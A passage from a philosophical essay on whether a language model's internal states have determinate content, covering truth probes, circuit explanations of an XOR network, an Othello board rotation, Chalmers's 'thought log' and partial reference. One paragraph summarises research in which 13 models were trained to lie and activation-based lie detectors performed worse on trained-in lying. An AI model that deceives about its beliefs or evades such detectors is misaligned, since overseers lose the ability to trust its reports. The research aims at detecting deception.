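*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) returns to the problem and treats accuracy and logical consistency as tests of whether a probe has found a model's beliefs. The paper points out that it is easy to add negations to a set of statements, but harder to remove every other property that coincides with truth.

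More recent work tries to separate truth from the model's own judgement. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, then applied them to the model's own answers. The scores did not always match whether an answer was correct, but they helped predict whether the model would retract it. The paper suggests that such probes may detect what the model believes rather than what is true. This favours the candidate "the model would say so" over truth, at least as a description of what the state correlates with.

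A model can also produce sentences that it doesn't otherwise treat as true. If a user asks it to play someone who thinks the earth is flat, "The earth is round" is still true, but the character would deny it. Ordinary questions can't separate what the model treats as true from what the current speaker would say, because the two usually agree. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests methods for detecting when a model says something it doesn't believe, and deals with their failures in role play and with spurious correlations.

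*Did you lie?* reports another difficulty with lie detectors. The researchers trained 13 models to lie and checked the reasoning the models wrote before answering for evidence that they believed the opposite of what they said. Detectors worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse when training had produced the lying. The detectors may partly track an instruction to lie rather than the conflict between what a model says and what it believes.

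Such tests need independent evidence of what a model believes, and the model's written reasoning isn't an ideal source. Chalmers cites findings that this reasoning is often wrong about why the model gave its answer. This makes it hard to discover the content of an internal state, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about that content.

### Many explanations of one small network

Complete data about a network can also fit several explanations of how it works. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network to compute XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could test every circuit, meaning every part that connected the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be read as a set of logical steps in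 about 536 ways on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and looking for units that might carry out the steps. To test a match, they copied a unit's value from a run on one input into a run on another and checked whether the output changed as it should under the procedure. They found 159 perfect matches, some for each procedure.

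Larger networks had even more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Méloux and colleagues also trained a much larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its final layers alone.

These totals overstate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network of the original size, the paper lists all 24 readings. One of the circuit's units receives the values of "not both inputs are 1" and "neither input is 1". On one reading, the unit computes "or" from these two values, while on another it copies "not both". The readings differ only if "neither" holds and "not both" fails, which is impossible. But other explanations differ on where a step takes place. In the same network, either of two units could be the one that registers whether at least one input is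 1, or perhaps both do, since a network may do the same work twice.

None of this makes the reference of the network's states indeterminate. The explanations differ on how the network computes XOR, but not on whether its inputs stand for light switches, votes or anything else. We therefore need to distinguish three situations that can all look like indeterminacy.

| Situation | Example | What would settle it? |
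|---|---|---|
| Too little data | Researchers have tested a truth probe only on statements like "Madrid is in Spain" | Statements like "Bats are blind" |
| Several valid descriptions of the computation | 85 circuits compute XOR perfectly | A stricter standard for explanations, if we need a single one at all |
| No fact about content | Everything that fixes content fits two candidates equally well | Nothing |

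Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation of a network only has to help people predict and control it. On that view, having several explanations may be harmless. They also found fewer explanations when a network learned up to four functions at once instead of one. Shea similarly expects more complex systems to leave less room for rival contents.

### Turning the Othello board

A permutation argument leaves an AI system's units as they are and changes what they stand for. Renaming unit 12 "unit 40" and updating every reference to it doesn't do this, because the unit still stands for whatever it stood for before. The same is true of swapping the labels 0 and 1 for a unit's two values, and Méloux and colleagues deliberately didn't count such swaps as new explanations.

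We can construct an alternative interpretation of the Othello network by rotating the board. A game starts with white tiles on d4 and e5 and black tiles on e4 and d5. A half turn swaps d4 with e5 and e4 with d5, so the starting position looks the same. The rules don't treat any square specially, so every legal game is still legal after the turn. We can then let each move symbol, and each state inside the network, stand for the square opposite its usual one. The state we took to represent a black tile on e4 now represents a black tile on d5.

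The probe fits this interpretation just as well, because the games that the network receives have turned too. The intervention also fits, since when researchers change the state from black to white, the network chooses moves that suit a white tile on d5, provided that we also read its moves in the new way. Quine's proxies would sometimes require us to change what "next to" or "between" stands for, but this interpretation doesn't. As with the two square roots of −1, swapping one interpretation for the other preserves the structure.

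If anything settles which of the two squares an internal state represents, it lies outside the network. Othello players use "e4" for a particular square, counting from a fixed corner of the board. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the network's symbols can inherit their referents from this practice, and the internal states that guide its use of those symbols could then get their referents from the symbols. But if a computer had generated the games in an invented notation that nobody had ever connected with a board, no fact would settle which square a state represented.

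### Chalmers's thought log

Chalmers argues that we need to know more about an AI system than which concepts are active in it. The concepts *kill* and *humans* could be active in a system that represents "Kill humans" or in one that represents "Don't kill humans". Knowing which proposition a system represents isn't enough either, because it might have an earthquake as a goal or believe that one has happened. He therefore proposes propositional interpretability, which explains a system by its beliefs, goals and similar attitudes. To avoid arguments about whether AI systems have minds, he also allows for attitudes in a weaker sense that applies even to thermostats.

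Chalmers's long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning the game and then a judgement, with probability 0.8, that a certain queen move will win. He asks about a network what Lewis asked about Karl, starting from the network's structure, activations and history, together with any relevant facts about its environment.

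He thinks most theories of content rely on information (what a state correlates with) or use (what it causes). Theories based on information work well for perception but less well for a concept such as democracy, while theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate. He notes that theories increasingly combine the two. In his view, no current method is enough to produce a thought log. Probes rely mainly on information, and researchers usually have to train a separate one for each proposition.

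Causal tracing, one method that relies on use, finds the activations most responsible for a particular answer. With its help, researchers edited a model so that it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. But given the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The advice about flights suggests that the edit changed a belief about the tower, but the failed continuation suggests that it changed only what the model says after the words "Eiffel Tower".

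Combining information and use can rule out many candidates, but the two can also conflict, as they do for the Golden Gate unit. A thought log with one proposition per entry would then record an arbitrary choice. Listing both candidates would be more accurate, and it would only modestly change Chalmers's proposal, since he already allows new notation where English can't express what a system represents.

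A thought log can't always be based on the network alone. Training on English texts from 1750 and on matching texts from Putnam's Twin Earth could produce two identical networks. If Putnam is right, "water" would refer to H₂O in one and to XYZ in the other. Chalmers suggests either adding facts about the environment or recording a description such as "the clear liquid around here". The description may be enough to predict what the network will do, but it doesn't specify which liquid the word refers to.

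### Training history in place of evolution

Suppose the "truth" state has a high value for the false sentence "Bats are blind", and the model answers that bats are blind. Has the state misrepresented what is true, or correctly represented what the model treats as true? The same problem arose in the case of the person who mistook a muddy zebra for a horse.

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property:

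- **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, at least in principle, be wrong about the property.

Harding gives the example of a language model that wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. One possible explanation is that a state inside the model marked "waltzes" as a verb, but this explains the mistake only if the state can be wrong. According to Harding, a state is wrong if it causes later processing to treat the input as having a property it lacks, which usually makes the system do worse at its task.

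*Representation in large language models* (2025) adopts almost the same criterion for information and a related one for use, but leaves out misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves. It also objects that criteria tied to a task make claims about representation less general. That may be a good reason to leave misrepresentation out of a checklist, but we need some standard of error to choose between "true" and "what the model thinks", and the model's task provides one. If the task is to answer correctly, the high value for "Bats are blind" caused a failure, so it makes sense to say that the state misrepresented the truth.

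Biological theories get an animal's task from natural selection, but Shea also counts learning, so training can play the same role for an AI system. Training is better documented than evolution, since engineers choose an explicit measure of success and adjust the network to improve it. They can also retrain the network on different data to see whether the same state develops, which nobody can do with an animal's evolution. But Harding points out that developers train language models in several stages with different measures of success.

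In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text. Under Shea's rule for the frog, a signal represents whatever condition explains success without an extra premise. An internal state that tracks what people tend to write helps to predict text directly, while one that tracks truth helps only if people mostly write what is true, so by this rule the state should represent what people write. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant similarly concludes that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic productions rather than directly representing the world.

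The argument is weaker for statements that nobody has written before. Few people, if any, have written down the sum of 3,481 and 2,764, so a state that correctly marks 6,245 as the answer can't reflect popular opinion about it. The text a careful writer would produce depends on the correct sum, so truth explains the model's success at least as directly as any fact about what people write. Similarly, the legal moves in Othello depend on the tiles on the board, which is good reason to say that the network's states represent the board and not just sequences of symbols.

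Later training can change the task again. If human graders reward answers they consider correct, a state may help because it tracks their opinions, but a program that checks answers to mathematical problems has no opinions to track. So the same "truth" state could persist because it tracks what people write in one part of training, what graders approve of in another, and what is true in a third.

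Training history also limits what further tests can show. Suppose the training data never separated truth from general acceptance, and researchers later find that the state has a low value for "Bats are blind", which is widely accepted but false. This shows how the model treats a new kind of case, but if only history fixes content, it can't settle whether the state represents truth or general acceptance. Dretske's appeal to a learning period had a similar difficulty with the muddy zebra. A naturalist can avoid the difficulty by letting content depend on what the state would do as well as how it developed, but then she has to say which matters more when they support different answers.

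### When a state partly represents each of two things

Field's notion of partial reference can apply to an internal state as well as a word. A state partly represents each of two things if the facts that fix content leave both as candidates and favour neither. Not knowing which of the two it represents isn't enough. Before anyone has tested the state on statements about bats where truth and popular belief differ, we should say that it represents one or the other and that nobody knows which.

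A state can respond to two things without partly representing each of them. If a unit responds equally to every bridge, and its effects concern bridges in general, it simply represents bridges. Researchers call units that respond to several unrelated things polysemantic. These units are more like the ambiguous word "bank" if the rest of the network's activity settles which thing is relevant on each occasion.

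"Partly represents each" is accurate when the tie remains after we have considered what sets the state off, what it does and how training produced it. Suppose half of the processes that depend on a state succeed because it tracks truth, and the other half because it tracks what people generally accept. Suppose also that training rewarded both to the same extent. The state would then be in the same position as Newton's word "mass". We could still apply Field's rule and accept whatever holds on both readings:

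| Claim | If the state represents truth | If it represents general acceptance | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high value for "Madrid is in Spain" is correct | True | True | True |
| A high value for "Madrid is in Peru" is correct | False | False | False |
| A high value for "Bats are blind" is a mistake | True | False | Neither |

The candidate interpretations of one state may also depend on how we interpret another, as with "gavagai" and "sanu". If a second state registers whether the question is about what is true or what people accept, we have to interpret the two states together.

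Field's relation doesn't come in degrees, so a probe's accuracy can't measure it. If a probe labels 80% of statements correctly, it doesn't follow that the state it reads is 80% about truth. The errors might come from a poor probe, from the model's own mistakes, or from a state that represents something other than truth.
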